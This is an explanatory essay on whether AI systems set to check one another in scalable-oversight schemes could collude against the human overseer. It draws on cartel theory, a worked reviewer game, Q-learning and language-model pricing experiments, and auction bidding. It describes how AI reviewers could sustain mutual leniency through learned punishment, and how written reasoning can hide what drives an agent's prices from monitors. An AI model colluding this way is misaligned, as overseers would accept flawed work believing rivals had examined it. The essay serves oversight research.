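# Could AI systems paid to check one another collude against the human overseer?

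## How competition among AIs is meant to inform an overseer, and what collusion would be

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. In several of its best-known proposals, AIs compete with one another and a human relies on the information that their competition reveals. Collusion, which economists have long studied in cartels, is one way this could fail. The AIs might earn more by going easy on each other than by competing, which would leave the human with bad information.

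The overseer in these proposals is the person or institution that relies on the AIs' answers and rewards good ones, but cannot verify every answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Automatic tests often can't replace a person because many of the tasks people care about have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes. Stronger systems are also harder to oversee. Engels and colleagues compared oversight methods in four games in 2025, and according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), every method's success rate fell as the overseen system got stronger.

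The reward is seldom money. Usually it is a score, which a training algorithm uses to make the behaviour that earned it more likely.

In debate, two AIs argue over whether an answer is correct, and a human judge picks the winner. The winner gets the reward, so each debater gains by showing where its opponent went wrong. In a prediction market, AIs bet on what the overseer will eventually conclude, and a trader that spots a mistaken price profits by correcting it. In market making, a related scheme that Hubinger proposed in 2020, one AI predicts the judge's verdict and another looks for information that would overturn the prediction. In mutual review, AIs inspect one another's work and earn points for the faults they report. When nobody knows the right answers, a peer-prediction rule can score a report by how well it helps predict what the other reviewers report.

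In all of these, an AI is rewarded for exposing an error. The overseer only has to recognise a mistake once a rival AI has pointed it out, which is often much easier than finding it. Similarly, a shopper gets a fair price without knowing what the goods cost to make, because shops compete. Any arrangement in which several AIs earn rewards by competing to inform an overseer can be called an oversight market.

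*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that safety schemes of this type tend to rely on the AIs having different objectives, so collusion undermines them immediately. It adds that very few studies have examined how well the schemes would hold up. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats this as an open problem and asks what "independence" would have to mean, precisely, for AIs that monitor one another. It also warns that AIs may coordinate on actions people would not expect, which would make their collusion harder to detect.

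Eric Drexler takes nearly the opposite view in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion tends to get harder as participants become more numerous and differ more in knowledge and role (auditors, competitors, specialists). A designer can build such differences into a group of AIs more readily than into a group of people, and he concludes that collusion among question-answering AIs is readily avoidable. Both sides could be right about different designs, since a debate has two participants and Drexler is considering larger, more varied groups. An exact definition of collusion helps in judging any one design, and economists have worked one out.

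### A high price is not yet a cartel

The theory of collusion comes from product markets. Competing firms each charge the price that maximises their own profit given what their rivals charge, but all of them would earn more if they raised prices together. This extra profit gives them a motive to form a cartel, and it comes from customers, who pay the higher prices.

Prices can be high without collusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Harrington (2019) imagines firms that lobby the government for a legal minimum price. Their prices end up supracompetitive, meaning above the level that would result if each firm maximised only its own immediate profit, but the firms have not colluded on price. By his definition, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments in which a firm that keeps its price high today can expect high prices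 from its rivals tomorrow, and a firm that undercuts them can expect retaliation. He compares it to a contract that no court will enforce, so the parties must enforce it themselves.

AI systems collude when they restrain competition among themselves to benefit at someone else's expense, and the arrangement holds because the others punish any agent that deviates. That punishment counts as enforcement if it makes deviating unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) explains that, in theory, the punishment must also respond to departures from a prescribed course of play, and that carrying it out must be in the punisher's own interest, because otherwise no one has reason to believe the threat.

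Agents can collude tacitly, without communication or agreement, by each responding to what the others do. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes firms that raise their profits this way to the detriment of consumers. Harrington argues that when pricing software colludes tacitly with no human involved, it does not violate the main US antitrust statute, because courts look for an agreement and there isn't one. An overseer faces a related problem, because cutting the communication channels between AIs hinders explicit deals but leaves tacit collusion possible as long as each AI can observe what the others did.

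Some authors use "collusion" less strictly. Hammond and colleagues count any unwanted cooperation between AIs as collusion, even when the AIs' interests coincide and they need no threats to keep cooperating. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats high prices as enough for "algorithmic collusion", though it acknowledges the narrower meaning. The neutral term "cartel-like outcome" describes the visible result (high prices, low trading or lenient reviews), whether or not anything enforces it.

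In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) describe a 2008 experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak let learning algorithms choose how much to produce. The algorithms held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Algorithms without memory cannot punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that these had failed to learn the best strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that collusion is usually called "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices and "spurious" when the algorithms merely fail to find a profitable price cut.

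One experiment can produce both high prices that are sustained by punishment and high prices that are not. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of his simulations. Where high prices lacked that support, the profitable deviations were typically worth only hundredths of a percent, so the two cases can be hard to distinguish in practice.

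### Two reviewers, one round

In a made-up game, two AIs review each other's work for an overseer. Each AI's work contains lapses that the other can see, and the reviewer can either report them or be lenient and pass the work. An AI earns 3 points if its own lapses go unreported and 2 more if it reports the other's. If its own lapses are reported, it does not get the 3 points, and any report it files earns only 1 point because it has been discredited as a reviewer.

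| | B is lenient | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A is lenient** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A reports** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by reporting, getting 5 points rather than 3 if B is lenient and 1 rather than 0 if B reports. The same is true for B, so both report and each earns 1. This is the Nash benchmark, the outcome of a single round in which no agent gains by changing only its own action. It serves as the competitive reference point. The joint-profit benchmark is the outcome that maximises the agents' combined reward. Here that is mutual leniency, which earns them 6 points in total, compared with 2 when both report, and the overseer learns the least from it.

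Calvano and colleagues place an outcome between the two benchmarks with an index, which they write as Δ:

Δ = (average reward − Nash reward) / (joint-profit reward − Nash reward)

Δ is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 under a full cartel. If the two reviewers averaged 2.5 points each per round, Δ would be (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.75.

Index values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the reward in the formula can be either a profit or a price. Calvano and colleagues use profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso study the same simulated market but use prices, with a Nash price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925. If both firms charged 1.70, the index would be 0.50 on the price scale and about 0.71 on the profit scale, calculated from the market's demand formula. Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and levels off near the monopoly price, so raising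 the price halfway to the monopoly level yields well over half of the extra profit.

The index measures only the outcome, so a value of 0.75 could come from a well-enforced cartel or from two reviewers that never learned that reporting would earn them more.

### The same two reviewers, round after round

Leniency breaks down when the reviewers play only one round. If they instead meet repeatedly, with no known last round, each can follow what economists call a trigger strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace to the economist Friedman. Under this strategy, each reviewer is lenient until either one reports, and then both report in every later round.

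Whether an AI would stick to leniency depends on how much it cares about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

An AI that stays lenient earns 3 in every round. Discounted and added up, that comes to

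3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An AI that reports earns 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, because leniency has ended for good:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Leniency holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 5δ + δ, or 4δ ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.5, leniency and reporting are both worth 6. At 0.9, leniency is worth 30 and reporting 14. At 0.2, leniency is worth 3.75 and reporting 5.25. Reporting gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3).

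The threat is also credible. Once a report has come in, each reviewer expects the other to report. Reporting then earns 1 and leniency earns 0, so each does best by carrying out the punishment.

The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. Suppose a breach is followed by two rounds of mutual reporting, after which leniency resumes. The AI that commits the breach gains 2 and loses 2δ + 2δ², so the threat deters a breach once δ reaches about 0.62. A single round of punishment never works in this game, because the AI loses only 2δ, which is less than 2 for any δ below 1.

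A δ above 0.5 makes leniency possible but not necessarily likely. Two reviewers that report in every round are also in equilibrium, at any δ, because neither gains by being lenient alone. Harrington similarly points out that a firm has reason to adopt a collusive strategy only if it believes the others have adopted it too. We can't tell from the algebra how agents that cannot talk would come to share that belief, and this is a large part of what we can learn from experiments with learning algorithms.

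### What collusion needs

The game yields four conditions to look for in any oversight market.

1. The agents must have a joint gain to make at someone else's expense. The reviewers have one because mutual leniency pays them 6 points and mutual reporting 2. If the overseer's payments always added up to the same total, one AI's gain would be the other's loss, and silence could not make both better off.
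2. They must meet repeatedly. In a single round there is no later round in which to punish anyone. A fixed last round that both foresee is nearly as bad for collusion in this game: both report in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by reporting in the round before it, and the reasoning runs back to the start.
3. They must put enough weight on the future. The threshold depends on the rewards. It is 0.5 in the reviewer game, and Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.40 for trigger strategies in their simulated market. A myopic agent, one with δ = 0, has no reason to hold back. AISI lists as an open question what training AIs to be myopic would do to the balance between safety and usefulness.
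4. Each must be able to see a deviation and answer it. Suppose a reviewer learns of a report only after the other has collected 5 points for two rounds running. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ has to reach about 0.71, and a delay of five rounds pushes it to about 0.87. If reports never come to light, leniency fails at every δ below 1. Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms a perfect view of past prices, which they consider realistic for many online marketplaces, and they note that algorithms without memory could not punish deviations at all.

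*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) compiles a longer list of conditions for collusion from research on human cartels. Besides mutual gains, repeated contact, monitoring among the members and credible punishment, it includes few participants, high barriers to newcomers and weak monitoring from outside. Scalable oversight starts from weak outside monitoring, since an overseer who could check everything would not need the AIs to compete. But the whole list describes agents that have to be held to an agreement. Two AIs that already share an aim, or two copies of one model that make the same mistakes, could produce lenient reviews without any of these conditions, as long as they are able to go easy on each other.

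Collusion among sellers harms customers, who pay more or go without, while collusion among AI reviewers harms the overseer, who accepts flawed work in the belief that rivals have examined it. Customers can at least see the price, but the overseer sees two clean reviews, just as it would if the work were good. Unlike customers, though, the overseer decides what the AIs earn, how often they meet and how much each of them learns about what the others did.

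## Pricing algorithms that learned to punish price cuts: the Q-learning experiments

In the reviewer game, leniency could last if each AI expected the other to punish a breach, but the algebra did not explain where that expectation would come from. Calvano and colleagues looked for an answer by simulating an artificial market in which simple learning programs set the prices. The programs were told nothing about the market or about collusion, and they could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of setting prices against each other, they were charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other usually cut too, and the first earned less overall than it would have without the cut.

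Economists still disagree about whether this was collusion, and the disagreement turns on how the programs learn.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

Each of two firms sells one product. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers and not all of them. With the baseline settings, firm 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

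where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 sets how readily customers switch. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

At the Nash price of about 1.47, the formula implies that roughly 94% of customers buy from one firm or the other. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, only 73% buy, but each firm's profit is 51% higher.

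The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each algorithm remembers only the two prices from the previous round, which is enough for it to punish a rival's price cut in the next round.

### How the algorithms learn

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. Here a situation is the pair of prices charged in the last round and an action is one of 15 prices, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation.

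After each round the algorithm updates a single cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

In this rule, s is the situation, a is the price charged and π is the profit earned. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in the baseline.

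Suppose a cell holds 5.80, the round's profit is 0.30, and the best estimate in the next row is 6.00. With α = 0.15, the new value is 0.85 × 5.80 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.83.

The last term lets an algorithm learn that a price cut is costly. If the rival responds to cuts with low prices, a cut leads to a row of low estimates, which lower the estimate for cutting. Each algorithm can learn the threat from the profits that follow its own experiments, so no one has to program it.

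In round t, each algorithm picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. The main experiment uses β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. Random choice alone updates each cell about 20 times on average.

A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million rounds depending on how much the algorithms explored.

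### What they charged

In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain Δ was 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, it stayed between 70% and 90%.

Adding firms weakened the effect, but the gain was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The drop may be partly due to poorer learning, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and over 750,000 with four. When the researchers let three firms explore more, the gain rose to nearly 75%. Early laboratory experiments with human sellers rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, although some later experiments did find it.

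Differences between the firms did little to help customers. When one firm's unit cost was half the other's, the firms' profit gain was still 76%. Customers benefited more when a further firm entered and left the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts were profitable.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the threat of punishment kept prices high or the algorithms had simply failed to learn to undercut each other. After each pair had settled, they made one algorithm charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round, given its rival's usual price. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the algorithm that had cut its price returned to its own learned strategy in the next round.

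One of the most common outcomes was a pair settling at a price of 1.78. The most profitable one-round cut from there is to about 1.62, which raises the cutter's profit from 0.323 to 0.355 according to the demand formula. In the next round, the rival drops to about 1.54 and the cutter, back on its own strategy, charges slightly more. The cutter's profit falls to about 0.25, so one round of retaliation costs it more than twice what it gained.

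Prices then climbed back, usually reaching their old level after five to seven rounds. Over the whole episode, cutting the price reduced an algorithm's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The algorithms never learned the permanent punishment that many textbook models use. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is because one algorithm will soon cut its price by chance while both are still experimenting, and a pair that punished permanently would then be stuck at low prices. The strategies that survived training could restart cooperation.

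Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review of the field, points out that undercutting a rival that has just cut its price may not be punishment, because an ordinary selfish competitor would do the same. He regards punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude only if the punisher gives up immediate profit to inflict it. The example above is ambiguous by that standard, because the rival charged about 1.54, which is also the most profitable one-round reply to 1.62.

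The responses to smaller cuts look less like ordinary competition. When one algorithm cut its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival's most profitable immediate reply would have been about 1.59, but it again went to roughly 1.54. The algorithm that had cut also lowered its price further, as if it expected the retaliation. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system simply returning to its resting point would not overshoot like this.

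### Algorithms with no future or no memory

If threats of punishment keep prices high, prices should fall when those threats cannot work. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering δ, the weight the algorithms give to future profits. The profit gain shrank smoothly from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35. Even a competitive pair of algorithms could show a gain of about 12%, because the exact Nash price is not among the 15 options and the nearest option above it is more profitable.

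When δ fell below 0.35, the gain rose again, contrary to theory, but stayed small. According to the researchers, this happens because lowering δ also gives new experience more weight relative to old, which disrupts learning while the rival is still experimenting. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also ended up close to the competitive outcome.

This is encouraging for an overseer because it suggests that short-sighted training removes most of the effect. But the result is for this learning rule in this market, and other simple learners have kept prices high without foresight or memory.

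### The case against calling it collusion

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, rebuilt the experiment with only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. Each algorithm then has just 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could identify every equilibrium instead of inferring strategies from price patterns.

There were three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both firms always charge the low price. In the second, both charge the high price until either one cuts its price, and then both charge the low price permanently. In the third, called win-stay-lose-shift, both charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price if they did not. After one firm cuts its price, both therefore charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

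Of 1,000 simulations, 41% ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% in the permanent punishment, and 3.6% with low prices throughout. About 53% settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good share of the high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that would pass a forced-deviation test without being in equilibrium. When firm 1 cuts its price, both firms charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price, and firm 1 loses overall if δ is above about 0.27. But firm 1's own strategy never punishes firm 2. Firm 2 could undercut it in every round and earn more. Forcing firm 2 to cut as well would expose this particular pair, so the example is a reason to test both sides. It also shows why average price paths are weak evidence about what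 any one pair has learned.

Calvano and colleagues had partly answered this objection. In their main experiment, they checked whether each algorithm's strategy was the best reply to the other's along the path of play. Both strategies were best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2%. The algorithms were therefore unlikely to be missing large gains in the 15-price market, but this doesn't establish what share of the sessions relied on threats. Frick's later simulations produced both enforced and unenforced high prices, which suggests that both may be present in Calvano's sessions too.

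The other main objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly. They need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 makes up less than 0.1% of its discounted total. For the first 165 rounds, the algorithms price almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the Nash profit in that period, but only because most of the prices they can choose from are above the Nash price. If the available prices were centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn 22% less than the Nash profit.

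The slowness is partly built in, because retaliation doesn't work as a deterrent when a rival's low price is too likely to be random. In the two-price market, permanent punishment becomes an equilibrium only when fewer than about 52% of choices are random, and win-stay-lose-shift only when fewer than about 29% are.

den Boer and colleagues also doubt that competing firms would both choose this algorithm. They matched it with Exp3, a standard learning rule that favours prices which have earned well and ignores what the rival charged. At δ = 0.9999, where there is time to learn, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on an index like Δ that counts discounted profit over the whole run. Against Exp3, the Q-learner scored 0.26 and Exp3 scored 0.62, so a firm would have had good reason to switch.

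The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but says this takes too long to matter to the firm. It adds that the firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, which looks more like the result of an explicit agreement than a substitute for one.

These are strong objections to the idea that shops will unintentionally form cartels by installing Q-learning software, but they are weaker when applied to AI systems that check one another. A developer can train AIs for millions of rounds before anyone relies on them, and may well have copies of one model, with the same settings, compete against each other. The early losses would then occur during training, when they wouldn't matter.

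If AIs learned to collude in training, the collusion would still have to work with new partners. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing pricing algorithms that had trained with different rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original pair. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, even with random exploration switched off. Swapping the AIs' partners would therefore help an overseer only if the AIs could not keep learning afterwards, or if the swaps came faster than they could adapt.

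### High prices without threats

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how algorithms that cannot threaten their rivals may still cooperate. The algorithms keep one value estimate per action and do not condition on what a rival did. Each usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally experiments.

Suppose both AIs in the reviewer game are lenient and earn 3 points a round, so each one's estimate for leniency is close to 3.

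1. One AI experiments with reporting and earns 5. After a few such experiments its estimate for reporting overtakes its estimate for leniency, and it starts to report regularly.
2. The other AI now earns 0 from leniency, so it soon switches to reporting as well.
3. Both earn 1 a round, and their estimates for reporting sink towards 1. Neither is lenient often enough to revise its estimate for leniency much, so that estimate stays too high.
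4. Once reporting looks worse than leniency, both go back to being lenient, at nearly the same time because they have had nearly the same experience. The cycle then starts again.

The algorithms experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's reward depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The algorithms then spend most of their time cooperating, even though each would earn more in any round by defecting.

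The trap depends on outdated estimates for actions the algorithm rarely takes. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance because it learns what each alternative would have earned. In the reviewer game, an overseer could tell a lenient AI after every round how many points a report would have earned. That would end this kind of leniency, but it might not end leniency sustained by a threat, which can persist even when the AI correctly estimates that reporting earns more points in the current round.

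Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found the same sensitivity in simulated price competition. Their algorithms kept prices high when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, but competed when they also accounted for what other prices would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can sustain the high prices in that setting without rewards or punishments. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the difference came from how the algorithms explored. Those used by Asker and his co-authors tried out prices mechanically, whereas those in the 2020 experiment tried them at random, which Calvano and his colleagues maintain leads to genuinely collusive strategies.

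The two accounts are compatible because they concern algorithms with different abilities. Banchio and Mantegazza show that high prices can arise without threats. But they exclude strategies that respond to past prices, so their result cannot rule out that the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues, which remember past prices, learned to use threats.

A learner can also push prices up by ignoring its rivals. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on software that leaves competitors out when it estimates demand. Such software can underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away, and so charge too much. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can rise even when neither seller makes a mistake. In its model, one seller uses a learning rule that does at least as well in the long run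 as the best fixed price. The other sets prices without reacting to the first, so it cannot make threats. If this second seller prices high, the learner does best by pricing just below it, and both can end up near monopoly prices.

An overseer who bans retaliation would therefore not necessarily restore competition, and giving the algorithms more prices to choose from does not reliably restore it either. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learners took turns setting prices. When they had few prices to choose from, they could settle into collusive equilibria. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices were uneven but still above the competitive level.

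### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether pricing software has this effect in real markets. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. No one had a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

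Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter or a local monopolist too, so this pattern points to weaker competition.

The study does not show how competition weakened. The researchers could not inspect the software, and there is no reason to assume it used Q-learning. They also could not make one station cut its price while holding everything else constant, so the higher margins could reflect learned punishment, coupled estimates, or rules that designers wrote into the software.

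## Language-model agents that set prices and bid

Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of rounds to raise prices, which is a good reason to doubt they would do so in practice. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is already trained, and its training text includes plenty about price wars and cartels. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let such models set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Within 300 rounds, the models were charging well above the competitive price.

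### Two prompts, two price levels

In every round, each firm's agent gets a prompt that states its unit cost and lists both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds. The prompt does not include the demand formula or the fact that the competitor is also an AI. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent writes down plans and insights, which go into its next prompt. The agents cannot send each other messages.

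Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. They compared two versions of the instructions that differed only in the last few lines. One, here called the profit prompt, repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

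The main experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which is more than three years old. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times for 300 rounds and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm earned about 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 at the Nash benchmark and 33.8 under a full cartel, so the profit index Δ was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the full-cartel level.

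In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which was two months old and is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit was only 27.2, a Δ of about 0.43. Under the demand formula, each firm would have earned about 32.5 if both had steadily charged 1.79. Some runs must therefore have had unequal prices or prices above the level that maximizes joint profit. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, but it was worse than GPT-4 at turning high prices into profit.

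Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality. When one firm used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm would therefore have some reason to choose the undercutting prompt. That incentive is absent if an overseer writes the prompts for all the AIs.

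Someone worried about collusion could ask the model about it. When asked through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, GPT-4 answered that it would not.

### Do the agents avoid price wars?

Unlike Q-learners, the language-model agents wrote plans that can be examined as evidence. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war or pricing war. An automatic measure of meaning rated 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from runs with the profit prompt.

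That is only about one sentence in 370, and a model's stated reasons may not drive its prices. To test whether they do, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it set the next price. Prices rose by an average of 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by an average of 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

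The plans therefore influence prices, but only slightly. The gap between the Nash and monopoly prices is about 0.45, and the larger increase is only 13% of that.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues give a reason not to rely on reading the plans. They altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, which considerably raised or lowered its prices. Seven language models checked its written reasoning for signs of collusion and could not detect the change. A plan can affect the price and still omit other things that affect it.

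Avoiding a price war makes sense only if the rival would start one. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the prices themselves and found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less, especially with the profit prompt. Whether this shows punishment is disputed. The estimated response was small. When the rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and the effect then faded.

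A rough calculation from the demand formula suggests that a response of the estimated size would not deter a firm from cutting its price. A firm that cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.61 for one round gains about 0.037 in profit, on the scale used for the Q-learners, and the response would later cost it about 0.02. However, the estimate comes mostly from ordinary price movements, and agents might respond more strongly to a sudden large cut.

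### Bidding less than an item is worth

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Both agents valued the item at v. In a single auction, competition pushes both bids up to v and leaves the bidders with no profit. In repeated auctions, the bidders can collude by keeping their bids low, which reduces the auctioneer's revenue.

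The wording of the prompt again affected how agents bid. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned an average of 0.115v each per round, while those told that higher bids win more often earned only 0.006v. Two bidders that bid almost nothing and won equally often would earn 0.5v each, so Δ was about 0.23 with the first wording and 0.01 with the second. Each wording was tested in only 12 runs, but the result matters for oversight because it shows that a single sentence in the instructions can decide whether two agents compete.

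### How much depends on who is playing

All these agents were close copies of one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the participants. Their main agent was a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on their own machines. They stated a discount factor δ in its prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one.

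A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues sometimes call the first outcome "sustained collusion", but it only requires similar prices, and pairs of myopic agents reached it at the competitive price. Each row below summarises 10 runs.

| Agents | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price | Above the Nash price for that number of sellers |
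|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two myopic | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, different model sizes | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51* | 2% | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58* | 8% | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
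| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.51* | 3% | 15% |

*Prices did not converge, so this is the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs.*

The paper measures every result against the Nash price for two sellers, $1.47. The demand formula gives lower Nash prices for more sellers, about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, and the last column uses these instead. Prices with five agents were therefore still at least 15% above the competitive level, and the paper's figure of 3% makes the market look more competitive than it was.

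Three agents did better than two, settling on $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier to settle on. The large change came with the fourth agent, when the average time to convergence rose from 208 rounds to 542 and the price fell well below the monopoly level. If the same pattern held in an oversight market, adding one more AI to a pair might do little to prevent collusion.

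#### Different aims and different information

Keppo and colleagues expected both unequal patience and unequal data to weaken collusion, because a short-sighted agent has no reason not to undercut its rival, and an agent that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice being undercut.

Their condition for missed deviations is easy to apply to the reviewer game. Suppose a reviewer notices the other's report only with probability ρ, and leniency continues whenever it doesn't. The threshold for leniency then rises from δ ≥ 0.5 to

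δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ)

With a 50% chance of detection, δ has to reach 0.67, and with a 25% chance it has to reach 0.80.

The results went in the predicted direction, but the prices that remained above the Nash level may not have been collusive. In a typical run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled at $1.60. The other settled at $1.55, which is close to ordinary undercutting, since its most profitable immediate reply would have been about $1.53. One seller was charging too much and the other took advantage of it, much as in Arunachaleswaran et al.'s model of high prices without threats.

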